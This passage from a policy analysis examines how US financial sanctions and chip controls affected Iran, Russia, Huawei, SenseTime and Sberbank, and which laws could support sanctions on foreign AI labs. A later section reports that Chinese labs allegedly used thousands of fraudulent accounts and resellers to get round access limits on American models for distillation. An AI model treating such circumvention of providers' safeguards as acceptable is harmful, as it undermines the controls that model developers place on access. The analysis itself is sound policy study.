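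The recovery may partly reflect weaker enforcement. In *Dropping the Baton* (2025), the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees complained that new sanctions on Russia "remain paused". A threat becomes less frightening when the government does not renew it or carry it out. But exports had already recovered by the summer of 2024, when the Biden administration was still increasing the pressure.

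Payments remained difficult even after trade recovered. In February 2025 the economist Elina Ribakova testified to a US commission on China that the threat had significantly hindered payment links and trade between China and Russia (Ribakova, 2025). More than a year later, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank described "constantly occurring gaps" in the payment system, with chains of intermediary banks that often reject a payment without saying why. Ma (2026), in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*, notes that the two countries already settled most of their trade in yuan and roubles by then. Changing the currency did not remove the problem because the Chinese banks were afraid for their dollar business elsewhere.

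The results look similar for the goods that Washington most wanted to stop. Western exports of sensitive technology to Russia collapsed in 2022 and never recovered, but Russia's total imports of it largely recovered within a year as suppliers in China and Hong Kong took over. When penalties reduced trade through Turkey in 2023 and 2024, more came through India. CSIS concludes that each round of secondary sanctions displaced the trade instead of stopping it, though Russia paid more and got worse equipment.

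The evidence on Executive Order 14114 is rougher than the evidence on SWIFT. It consists mainly of customs totals and bankers' statements to reporters, with no comparison group, and Jiao and Wei's data end nine days after Biden signed the order. Some of the fall in March 2024 might have happened anyway. But many banks in several countries stopped the same kind of payment within a few months of the same threat, and it is hard to think of another reason.

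### Did the damage change policy?

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement is the best example of payment sanctions helping to change a government's policy. Iran signed after its oil exports had halved, its voters had elected a president who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and its negotiators had made access to banks and oil markets one of their main demands. The United States also made concessions, most importantly letting Iran continue to enrich some uranium. Six powers made the same limited demand, and Iran had reason to expect sanctions relief if it agreed.

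After 2018 the damage to Iran was at least as great as before, but the United States acted mostly alone and asked for much more. Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% allowed by the 2015 nuclear agreement, and in February 2026 the dispute became a war. Neither the 2022 measures against Russia nor Executive Order 14114 made it withdraw from Ukraine.

The sanctions also did not stop Iran from getting money and parts for its nuclear programme. Its centrifuges increased from fewer than 9,000 in 2010 to about 19,000 at the end of 2013, while its oil exports fell by half. The programme was cheap relative to the economy, and the government made others bear the shortage. However, Iran built its centrifuges at home, while an AI lab that rents computers abroad has to pay foreigners every month.

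### From oil to rented computing

China's exports to Russia were worth $11.2 billion in October 2026, spread over a huge number of payments. An AI lab that spends $1 billion a year on foreign computing would have to pay about $83 million a month, less than 1% of the value of that month's exports, and perhaps to only three or four companies.

Several things that hurt Russian importers would hardly trouble such a lab. The small border banks could not handle a whole country's trade, but one of them could easily handle a dozen payments a month. An 18-day delay, serious for a shopkeeper waiting for stock, would matter little to a lab that can pay its rent a quarter ahead. Computing crosses no border post, so a suspicious bank would have no customs papers to ask for. And Beijing would presumably want its banks to find a way to serve a leading AI lab, much as it did with oil. But a start-up without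 political friends or a legal department would be in the same position as the small Russian importer.

An AI lab could also be easier to stop because it has fewer possible suppliers to pay. Russia could buy the same electronic parts from hundreds of traders in a dozen countries, so when one route closed, it could use another. Relatively few companies operate large clusters of advanced chips, and Treasury officials could speak to most of them in a few weeks. Resellers could hide who was really renting the clusters, but the clusters are hard to move.

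A burner bank also solves only part of the lab's problem, because the recipient still has to accept the money. In China's trade with Russia, the exporters being paid were Chinese, and they could open accounts at an obscure bank in Heilongjiang if necessary. The lab from the previous section has to pay its landlord, a company in Malaysia. The Chinese government can find a bank for the lab, but it has much less influence over the landlord. If the landlord has dollar loans or American suppliers, it has its own reasons to refuse the money, however the lab sends it.

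## What did US sanctions do to Huawei, SenseTime and Sberbank?

The sanctions on Iran and Russia were meant to hurt whole economies, but the United States has also sanctioned individual AI developers, with measures of very different strength. SenseTime, which was founded in Hong Kong and sells facial-recognition software and language models, lost American investors. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, telecoms equipment and AI chips, lost access to the foreign factories that made its chips but could still use dollars. Sberbank, the Russian bank that developed the GigaChat chatbot, lost access to both chips and dollar payments.

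| Company | Ban on American investors | Controls on chips and technology | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | December 2021 | Entity List for its Beijing subsidiary, October 2019; limits on advanced chips for all of China, October 2022 | No |
| Huawei | January 2021 | Entity List, May 2019; a special rule on foreign-made chips, May 2020 | No |
| Sberbank | Included in the blocking sanctions | Controls on all of Russia, February 2022 | April 2022 |

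### How HSBC's records led to Huawei

Huawei's legal trouble over dollar payments began with Skycom, a small company registered in Hong Kong that worked mainly in Iran. A Huawei subsidiary owned Skycom until November 2007, when it transferred the shares to Canicula, another company Huawei controlled. Reuters' *HSBC probe helped lead to U.S. charges against Huawei CFO* reports that Huawei lent Canicula about €14 million to buy Skycom, and that Canicula repaid the loan with Skycom's money.

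Between 2010 and 2014, Skycom made about $100 million of dollar transactions through HSBC, where it had an account, and all of them cleared in the United States. At least some of the money supported work in Iran. Skycom's accounts in Asia sent at least $7.5 million, in about 80 payments, to a British staffing company that supplied engineers to Iranian telecoms projects. These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder.

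In late 2012 and early 2013, Reuters published articles linking Huawei to Skycom, and Huawei's banks asked for an explanation. On 22 August 2013, Meng gave a slide presentation to an HSBC executive in Hong Kong. She described Skycom as a business partner and said that Huawei had sold all its shares in it. HSBC kept Huawei as a customer at the time. In the 2021 agreement, Meng accepted that her statements about Skycom were untrue.

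HSBC's 2012 settlement with the Justice Department required the bank to cooperate with other investigations for five years. In late 2016 it hired a law firm to examine its Huawei accounts. The investigators conducted more than 100 interviews and reviewed over 292,000 emails, and the bank presented the results to prosecutors at least four times between February and July 2017. The Justice Department dropped its charges against HSBC that December. According to the indictment, HSBC told Huawei at around the same time that it was ending their relationship.

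Huawei's lawyers later alleged that prosecutors had overlooked continuing misconduct at HSBC in return for its help, according to City A.M.'s *US prosecutors overlooked HSBC sanctions breaches in exchange for help targeting Huawei*. HSBC replied that it had a legal duty to hand over the information. Both accounts imply that the US government could get a British bank's records of a Chinese customer because the bank needed to stay on good terms with US authorities. This is an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, with the information coming from a bank rather than from SWIFT.

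Canadian police arrested Meng in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States. She spent almost three years under house arrest there and returned to China on 24 September 2021 (*Huawei's Meng Wanzhou Released to China After Entering into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*). She did not plead guilty, and prosecutors later dropped the charges against her, but the case against Huawei continued.

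### The verdict of November 2026

Prosecutors tried to settle with Huawei, but one of them told the court that the talks had "ended in an impasse" (Global News, *China's Huawei faces potential January 2026 trial in U.S. criminal case*). The judge refused to dismiss the charges in July 2025. In April 2026 prosecutors filed a shorter list of charges, and the judge moved the trial from June to September (Bishop 2026, *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*).

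On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Freifeld (2026) reports in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* that prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses and the defence called 15. The jury also convicted three subsidiaries, two of them American, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026).

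The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiring to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise. Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalties could total billions of dollars (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

Huawei's offence in the bank fraud case was to deceive its banks about whom its dollar payments were for. Huawei itself could lawfully use dollars, and the charges did not depend on any sanctions against it. A Chinese AI lab could therefore face similar charges without being on any list if it rented restricted computing through a shell company and lied to its bank about who owned the shell.

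An appeal could also clarify how far the law applies outside the United States. Before the trial, JURIST expected the defence to object that much of the conduct took place abroad (*US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei*, 2025).

The prosecution has been a very slow way to restrain Huawei, though. The company will be sentenced about 13 years after Skycom's last payments in the case, and its annual revenue has roughly tripled since 2014. Losing HSBC had no visible effect on its sales, which grew by almost 20% in 2018. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that Standard Chartered had also stopped offering Huawei new services, but that Citigroup still handled the company's everyday banking outside the United States.

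### Huawei loses its chip factories

When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Google stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei phones. But chips made abroad could generally still be sold to Huawei without a licence if American parts and technology accounted for no more than 25% of their value, so Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, could continue to make the processors that Huawei designed.

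In May 2020 the Commerce Department closed most of this gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over some goods made entirely abroad because their makers used American technology or equipment. TSMC's factories depend on American machines, so TSMC needed a US licence to make a chip to Huawei's design. In August the department extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, which stopped Huawei from buying a similar processor from a competitor. TSMC's deliveries to Huawei ended in mid-September 2020.

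The foreign direct product rule resembles dollar clearing in one respect. TSMC had to refuse Huawei's orders because it could not make chips without American technology, just as a bank in Kuala Lumpur that needs an account in New York has to refuse a sanctioned customer. However, another currency can sometimes replace the dollar within weeks, while nobody could replace TSMC's machines that quickly.

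Huawei's results show when the controls began to hurt the company. The figures for 2018 to 2024 come from its annual reports, the 2025 figures from Huawei (2026), and the figures for the first half of 2026 from Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026).

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research and development (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
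| 2018 | 721 | 101 | 14% |
| 2019 | 859 | 132 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891 | 142 | 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 143 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642 | 162 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704 | 165 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862 | 180 | 21% |
| 2025 | 881 | 192 | 22% |
| First half of 2026 | 468 | 121 | 26% |

Huawei's revenue grew by 19% in 2019, the year it was added to the Entity List, and fell by 29% in 2021, its first full year without chips from TSMC. Sales of phones and other consumer products dropped by about half, which accounts for 94% of the total fall. Part of that drop came from losing Honor, a cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020 because it could not get enough components. Sales to telecoms operators fell by only 7%, and sales to other businesses rose slightly.

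The Huawei products that collapsed were the ones that needed the most advanced chips. Banking trouble was probably not an important cause, because it should also have badly hurt the company's telecoms business, which depended on large payments from operators in many countries.

The controls also did not cut Huawei off completely. The Commerce Department approved licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to documents released by a congressional committee. Qualcomm, for instance, could sell processors for older 4G phones to Huawei. In August 2023, Huawei returned to 5G with a phone that used a processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. By the end of 2024, Huawei had recovered most of its lost revenue.

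Huawei's recovery came mainly from sales in China, which accounted for a little over half of its revenue in 2018 and about 70% in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025*. Sales outside China, measured in yuan, are still well below their 2018 level. This is partly because some governments banned Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, a measure separate from financial sanctions and chip controls.

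Huawei's research spending almost doubled between 2018 and 2025, while its revenue grew by 22%. Its net profit fell by 36% in the first half of 2026, which Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributes mainly to research spending and more expensive components.

### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei launched the Ascend 910, its first large chip for training AI models, in August 2019, and TSMC made it. After the 2020 rule, Huawei moved production to SMIC, whose technology was several years behind TSMC's, but it also obtained TSMC products indirectly. CSIS wrote in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, apparently to fill orders from Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The later Ascend 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for up to a million chips.

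Huawei doesn't publish its AI chip output, and outside estimates differ widely. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated it at about 500,000 in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Some of the difference may depend on whether the estimates include chips built from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips alone in 2026.

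There are still too few of these chips. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters that the company could not make enough AI chips and servers even for mainland China, and so had no plan for a full expansion abroad. *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026) reports his remarks, along with the view of Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the verdict would strengthen Beijing's support for the company. Huawei has customers with money but not enough chips to sell them, as one would expect from a control on manufacturing. Payment sanctions would tend to leave a company with chips to sell but customers who could not pay for them.

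### The sanctions Huawei did not get

An order by President Trump that took effect in January 2021 banned Americans from investing in Huawei and other companies with alleged military ties, and President Biden continued the ban that June. The ban covered little of Huawei's financing, because its employees own the company through a trade union committee and its shares do not trade on any exchange. It did cover Huawei's dollar bonds, but the company had already begun to borrow at home. In October 2019 Huawei sold its first bonds in mainland China, raising 3 billion yuan for three years at 3.48% interest, a low rate for a company on a US blacklist.

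The United States never put Huawei under blocking sanctions, but in December 2019 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had considered doing so earlier that year, by adding it to the SDN list, and had shelved the plan. Foreign telecoms operators would have had to stop paying Huawei in dollars, and many relied on it to maintain their networks. The government could have protected them with general licences, but only very broad ones.

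Huawei's history therefore provides almost no evidence of how blocking sanctions affect a large Chinese technology company. In 2025 it earned roughly $35 billion outside China. Under blocking sanctions, some of its customers there would probably have found ways to pay in other currencies, and others would have switched to Ericsson or Nokia. Nobody has tested how many would have done each.

### SenseTime and the investment ban

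SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong when the Treasury put it on the NS-CMIC list on 10 December 2021. The Treasury accused it of developing software that could identify a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime denied the accusations and postponed the sale three days later.

The Treasury had named a Hong Kong subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, but the company selling shares was its parent, SenseTime Group Inc. Since the 50 percent rule does not apply to this list, lawyers could argue that the ban did not cover the new shares. SenseTime excluded American investors anyway. It reopened the sale on 20 December, and its shares began trading on the 30th, about two weeks later than planned.

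SenseTime raised HK$5.78 billion ($740 million), the same amount the original sale would have raised at that price. The price was at the bottom of the announced range of HK$3.85 to HK$3.99, but the range had not changed. Investors who had committed in advance, several of them funds linked to the Chinese state, took more than two-thirds of the shares, a larger amount than before the ban. The state apparently replaced the money lost because of the ban, though the amount was not large.

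SenseTime's shares lost almost half their value on 30 June 2022, when early investors were first free to sell. The company still raised about HK$7.3 billion, more than in its original listing, by selling new shares three times between June 2024 and July 2025. It had to accept HK$1.20 to HK$1.50 a share. A larger pool of buyers might have paid more, but SenseTime had also lost billions of yuan every year, which would deter investors from any country.

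| Year | SenseTime's revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 4.7 |
| 2022 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 3.8 |

The fall after 2021 came mostly from lower sales of surveillance and traffic systems to Chinese cities, not from the ban. These sales dropped by about half in 2022 as local governments ran short of money during the pandemic. The cities paid in yuan and had no reason to care about an American investment list. SenseTime had also grown in 2020 and 2021 despite the Entity List, partly because the listing covered only its Beijing subsidiary.

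SenseTime also continued to develop AI. It released its first SenseNova language model in April 2023. The sixth version, released two years later, had more than 600 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. SenseTime's computing capacity almost doubled in 2024, and generative AI provided nearly two-thirds of its revenue that year. The company has become less prominent than DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it is hard to attribute this to Treasury sanctions, because Alibaba had far more money and DeepSeek made better models with few people.

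An investment ban is the mildest financial sanction an AI company can face, and it delayed SenseTime's share sale by two weeks. It might have done more harm to a start-up that relied mainly on American venture capital and had no state fund willing to invest.

### Sberbank under blocking sanctions

Sberbank fared much worse. Its Austrian subsidiary, Sberbank Europe, was the first part to fail. Customers withdrew so much money in the days after the invasion of Ukraine that the European Central Bank declared the subsidiary "failing or likely to fail" on 28 February 2022, more than a month before the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank. Sberbank also sold its subsidiary in Kazakhstan that year, and its group profit fell by 78%, from 1.25 trillion roubles to 270 billion.

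Profit then rose above its pre-war level, to 1.5 trillion roubles in 2023 and 1.6 trillion in 2024. Most of Sberbank's customers are Russian households and companies that borrow and save in roubles, and sanctions drove away some of its foreign competitors. Subsidised mortgages also brought in business. Blocking sanctions took away most of Sberbank's international business but left it with more money for AI.

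Sberbank claims that AI brought it more than 350 billion roubles in 2023 through extra income and lower costs. Outsiders cannot verify this estimate, but even a fraction of that sum would explain why the bank has kept building its own models instead of waiting for easier conditions.

Blocking sanctions also cut Sberbank off from American services. In April 2022 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, suspended accounts of Sberbank's AI laboratory. Apple and Google removed the bank's apps from their stores. Sberbank would have lost these services even if it had never tried to make a payment.

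### Where GigaChat gets its computing

In November 2021 Sberbank opened a supercomputer called Christofari Neo with roughly 800 Nvidia A100 chips. Three months later the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia and applied the foreign direct product rule to the whole country. Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022. Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI work, were the hardest hardware to replace.

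Sberbank released GigaChat in April 2023 despite US sanctions. In November 2025 it published the weights of a far larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters and uses about 36 billion of them for each token. It has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Sberbank says it trained its own version from scratch.

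The similarity allows a rough estimate of how much computing Sberbank needed. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, or roughly 2,000 chips running for two months. If Sberbank used about as much text and trained as efficiently, it needed a similar amount. An A100 is perhaps a third as fast as an H800, so training on Christofari Neo alone would have taken more than a year. Sberbank most likely obtained newer chips after the export ban or rented them.

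Advanced AI chips did reach Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers containing such chips to Russian traders between April and August 2024. The servers were worth about $300 million. Each could hold eight chips, or almost 9,000 in total. The trade records do not identify the final users, so none of the chips can be traced to Sberbank. But the Russian buyers were able to get the servers and pay for them during the months when foreign banks were most nervous about Russian payments.

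This many chips is enough to train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3 a year later, but far too few for the largest American projects, which use hundreds of thousands. Sberbank's model was also a preview, without the extra training in step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek had given its R1 model in January 2025.

Sberbank has mostly published results from tests in Russian. In March 2025 it announced that GigaChat 2 Max had come first on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark that Sberbank researchers helped create. A good score there is useful to Russian customers, but it does not show that GigaChat is close to the best models overall.

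Foreign open-weight models have made up for some of the missing computing power. Sberbank has borrowed DeepSeek's design, and its Kandinsky 5 video generator uses ready-made parts from Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. In early 2025, Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of a Qwen model. These models are free to download, so there is no payment for a bank or OFAC to stop.

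Yandex offers a rough comparison, because it faced the same chip controls as Sberbank but was not under US blocking sanctions when it released that model. If losing dollar payments had been a major obstacle, Yandex should have had a clear advantage, but it was Sberbank that trained a very large model from scratch. The comparison is far from exact, since Sberbank is richer and the Russian state owns just over half of it. Still, it is hard to find any sign in GigaChat of damage from blocking sanctions alone.

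### When a government protects the target

Sberbank's owner, the Russian state, had good reason to protect it, and economists have studied how often the state protected other companies. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2020) examined Russian firms that the United States and the EU sanctioned after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. They compared each firm's accounts before and after sanctions with those of similar firms that were not sanctioned.

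The sanctioned firms lost roughly a quarter of their revenue, half the value of their assets and a third of their employees compared with firms that were not sanctioned. But sanctioned firms that the Russian government considered strategic did much better than the rest. Ahn and Ludema conclude that the government shielded them, for example with contracts and loans, and that the Russian state therefore bore part of the cost of the sanctions.

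Dzhamilya Nigmatulina's *Sanctions and Misallocation* finds that, over the same period, sanctioned firms ended up with more capital than comparable firms because state support more than made up for their losses. The Russian economy became less productive because money went to politically important companies instead of ones that would have used it better.

The studies reach different results for the average firm, probably because they use different samples and comparison groups. Both found that state support determined which firms suffered. They are weak evidence about AI developers, because many of the firms were in energy, defence or construction, and some of the 2014 sanctions only limited long-term borrowing. A government can replace a loan fairly easily, but it can't supply an advanced chip that nobody in the country knows how to make.

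When Huawei had to sell Honor, a group led by a company owned by the city of Shenzhen bought it. The sale helped lift Huawei's net profit by 76% in 2021, even though its revenue fell sharply that year. Huawei also reported about 6.6 billion yuan of government grants in 2022, equal to only about 4% of its research spending. That figure excludes the much larger sums the state invested in chip factories Huawei depends on. This money kept Huawei's research going through its worst years, but six years after the break with TSMC, the company still could not make enough AI chips.

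A small AI lab's protection would depend on how much the government valued it. Beijing would almost certainly support DeepSeek. A start-up with twenty employees might fare more like the non-strategic Russian firms that lost a quarter of their revenue, and it could lose its best engineers to a larger company before any help arrived.

### What the cases cannot separate

Huawei gives the clearest evidence because its losses came one at a time. It lost a major bank in 2017 and American suppliers in 2019, but kept growing after each. Its revenue fell only after it lost access to the factories that made its chips. The main weakness of this evidence is that the effects could overlap. Huawei had stockpiled components, so some of the harm from the 2019 Entity List restrictions may have appeared only in 2021, when the stocks ran down.

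Within the same few weeks, Sberbank lost dollar payments, advanced chips, foreign software, many Western partners and some of its researchers, who left Russia because of the war. GigaChat did not exist in 2022, so it can't be compared before and after these losses. Together they left Sberbank about a year behind a leading Chinese open-weight model, but there is no way to tell how much of that gap each one caused.

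Both kinds of sanction can also affect the same purchase. A Russian buyer of smuggled servers pays extra to the trader who breaks the export rules and to the intermediaries who move the money. Bloomberg's figures show only the total. If banks had refused the payments, the servers might have stayed in India, and export controls would have appeared to work.

Huawei and Sberbank both earn most of their money at home, in their own currency, and run their own data centres. Neither is a good guide to how sanctions would affect a lab that has to pay for rented data centre space abroad, for example in Malaysia.

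## Could US law support sanctions on a foreign AI lab, and has it been used?

US law already lets the government cut a foreign AI lab off from dollar payments. In October 2026 the State and Treasury Departments did this to Zhisuan, a small Chinese AI start-up whose founder had stolen thousands of pages of confidential documents from Google, his employer. The government has also threatened to sanction China's leading labs, which it accuses of distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is much less clear whether distillation breaks any US law.

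### The accusations against Chinese labs

Distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, is common in the AI industry. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026). American developers also train models on the output of Chinese ones. Asia Times reports that Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

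The present dispute is about Chinese companies that allegedly used false accounts and resellers to reach American models that were closed to them. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around its restrictions. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

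The dispute led to a threat of sanctions in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap open-weight model that many American companies began to use. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The same week the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that when Chinese companies' distillation amounts to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as vital to open models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). That distinction would let the government punish particular companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

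In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that the six had taken billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development.

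The advisory is weak evidence for that last claim. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the twelve include OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the alleged distillation. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These problems don't refute the general accusation, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported such campaigns separately, but they would help a lab's lawyers if the government relied on the advisory in court.

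Even some supporters of sanctions doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argues that DeepSeek made R1 efficient mainly by changing its own training methods. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek built one of China's strongest models with far fewer Claude exchanges than its rivals used. But Anthropic could count only the accounts it had detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models. American and British government testers found that the cyber abilities of Moonshot's K3 were well below those of other leading models, so Moonshot did not reproduce everything Fable could do.

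### The October sanctions

The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities on 19 October 2026 under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), which authorises sanctions on foreigners for significant theft of US trade secrets.

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, founded Zhisuan in 2023 and claimed it could replicate Google's AI infrastructure in China. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, gave it seed money in return for a stake. The other three targets are investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) and OFAC's listings.

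A jury convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department is appealing. PAIPA requires theft of trade secrets but not espionage, so the dismissal does not undermine the sanctions.

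OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out five restrictions:

| Restriction | What it forbids | Effect on a dollar payment |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking of property | All transactions with the company within US reach, except imports of goods | A New York bank must freeze the money |
| Loans | US banks may not lend the company more than $10 million in any 12 months, with an exception | None directly |
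| Foreign exchange | Currency trades under US jurisdiction in which the company has an interest | A US bank may not turn its yuan into dollars |
| Banking transactions | Transfers to, from or through any bank, so far as US jurisdiction extends | A New York bank may not pass the money on |
| Investment | US persons may not buy significant amounts of the company's shares or debt | None directly |

Blocking makes the other four penalties almost redundant, since a bank that has to freeze a company's money cannot exchange or transfer it. The government probably imposed all five because PAIPA requires at least five penalties from a menu of twelve. Officials could instead target mainly payments by leaving out blocking and choosing the bans on currency trades and bank transfers, along with the Entity List, the loan limit and the investment ban. A lab sanctioned this way could not pay its rent in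 dollars, but its American property would not be frozen and American companies could still use its free models.

The two payment restrictions cover only transactions under US jurisdiction. If a customer in Shanghai pays Zhisuan in yuan through a Chinese bank, neither applies. Two of the MiraclePlus vehicles are yuan funds, so they may have few dollar payments for the restrictions to block.

The sanctions might matter more to the start-ups MiraclePlus has invested in. An incubator normally holds a minority stake, so the 50 percent rule would not block these companies. But an American investor could not buy MiraclePlus's shares in a start-up, and might avoid that start-up altogether.

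OFAC put the five entities on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which it uses for targets whose restrictions vary. A bank that screens payments only against the SDN list would miss them, even though it would still have to freeze their money. OFAC also issued two general licences. One permits certain wind-down transactions until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

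### Both uses of PAIPA followed a criminal conviction

The government had used PAIPA only once before. On 24 February 2026 it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells hacking tools, along with its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, had pleaded guilty to stealing eight such tools from his employer and selling them to a Russian broker, which the Treasury identified as Operation Zero. The two companies received the same five restrictions as the MiraclePlus funds, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. At the same time, OFAC put them on the SDN list under an older order on cyber attacks.

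In both cases an employee had taken secret material from an American company, and the government had won a conviction before it imposed sanctions. It has no comparable conviction for distillation. A lab that hired an engineer who brought stolen files would be a far easier target under PAIPA than one that trained a model on Claude's answers to millions of questions.

None of the six companies in the September advisory appears to have come under blocking sanctions by early December 2026. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military rather than for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel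 had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### The legal routes to sanctions

The government could base sanctions on a leading lab on any of three existing laws or orders, and Congress is considering a fourth.

| Legal basis | What the lab must have done | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new emergency under IEEPA | Whatever the president's order specifies | No emergency declared over distillation |
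| Executive Order 13694, on cyber attacks | Misappropriated economic resources by cyber means for commercial gain, among other grounds | In force; used against Operation Zero |
| PAIPA | Knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of US trade secrets | In force; used twice |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Carried out a "model extraction attack" | Not law |

Declaring a new national emergency would give the government the most freedom. The president would have to declare that foreign copying of American AI was an unusual and extraordinary threat, and courts have almost never overruled such a declaration. His order could then define the offence as distillation through fraudulent accounts, which would avoid the question of whether a model's answers are trade secrets.

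Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute prefers this route in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, partly because a new order could include measures milder than blocking. For example, it could bar American cloud companies from renting computing power to a lab for training. The Treasury has already used IEEPA similarly in its Russia sanctions, which cover some cloud services. A new order could also threaten the correspondent accounts of foreign banks that serve the lab, as Executive Order 14114 did for banks that handled Russian payments.

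Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015, would be quicker because the emergency behind it is already in force. Khawam thinks it might cover distillation, but this is uncertain because the order was written for hackers, and a distiller sends questions through the same interface as a paying customer. The order would more easily cover a lab that used false identities after the company had shut it out. OFAC can also block anyone who materially assists a person blocked under the order, which could include a foreign bank or a data-centre landlord. But the order allows only full blocking, which is a drastic penalty for a bank whose customer has distilled a model.

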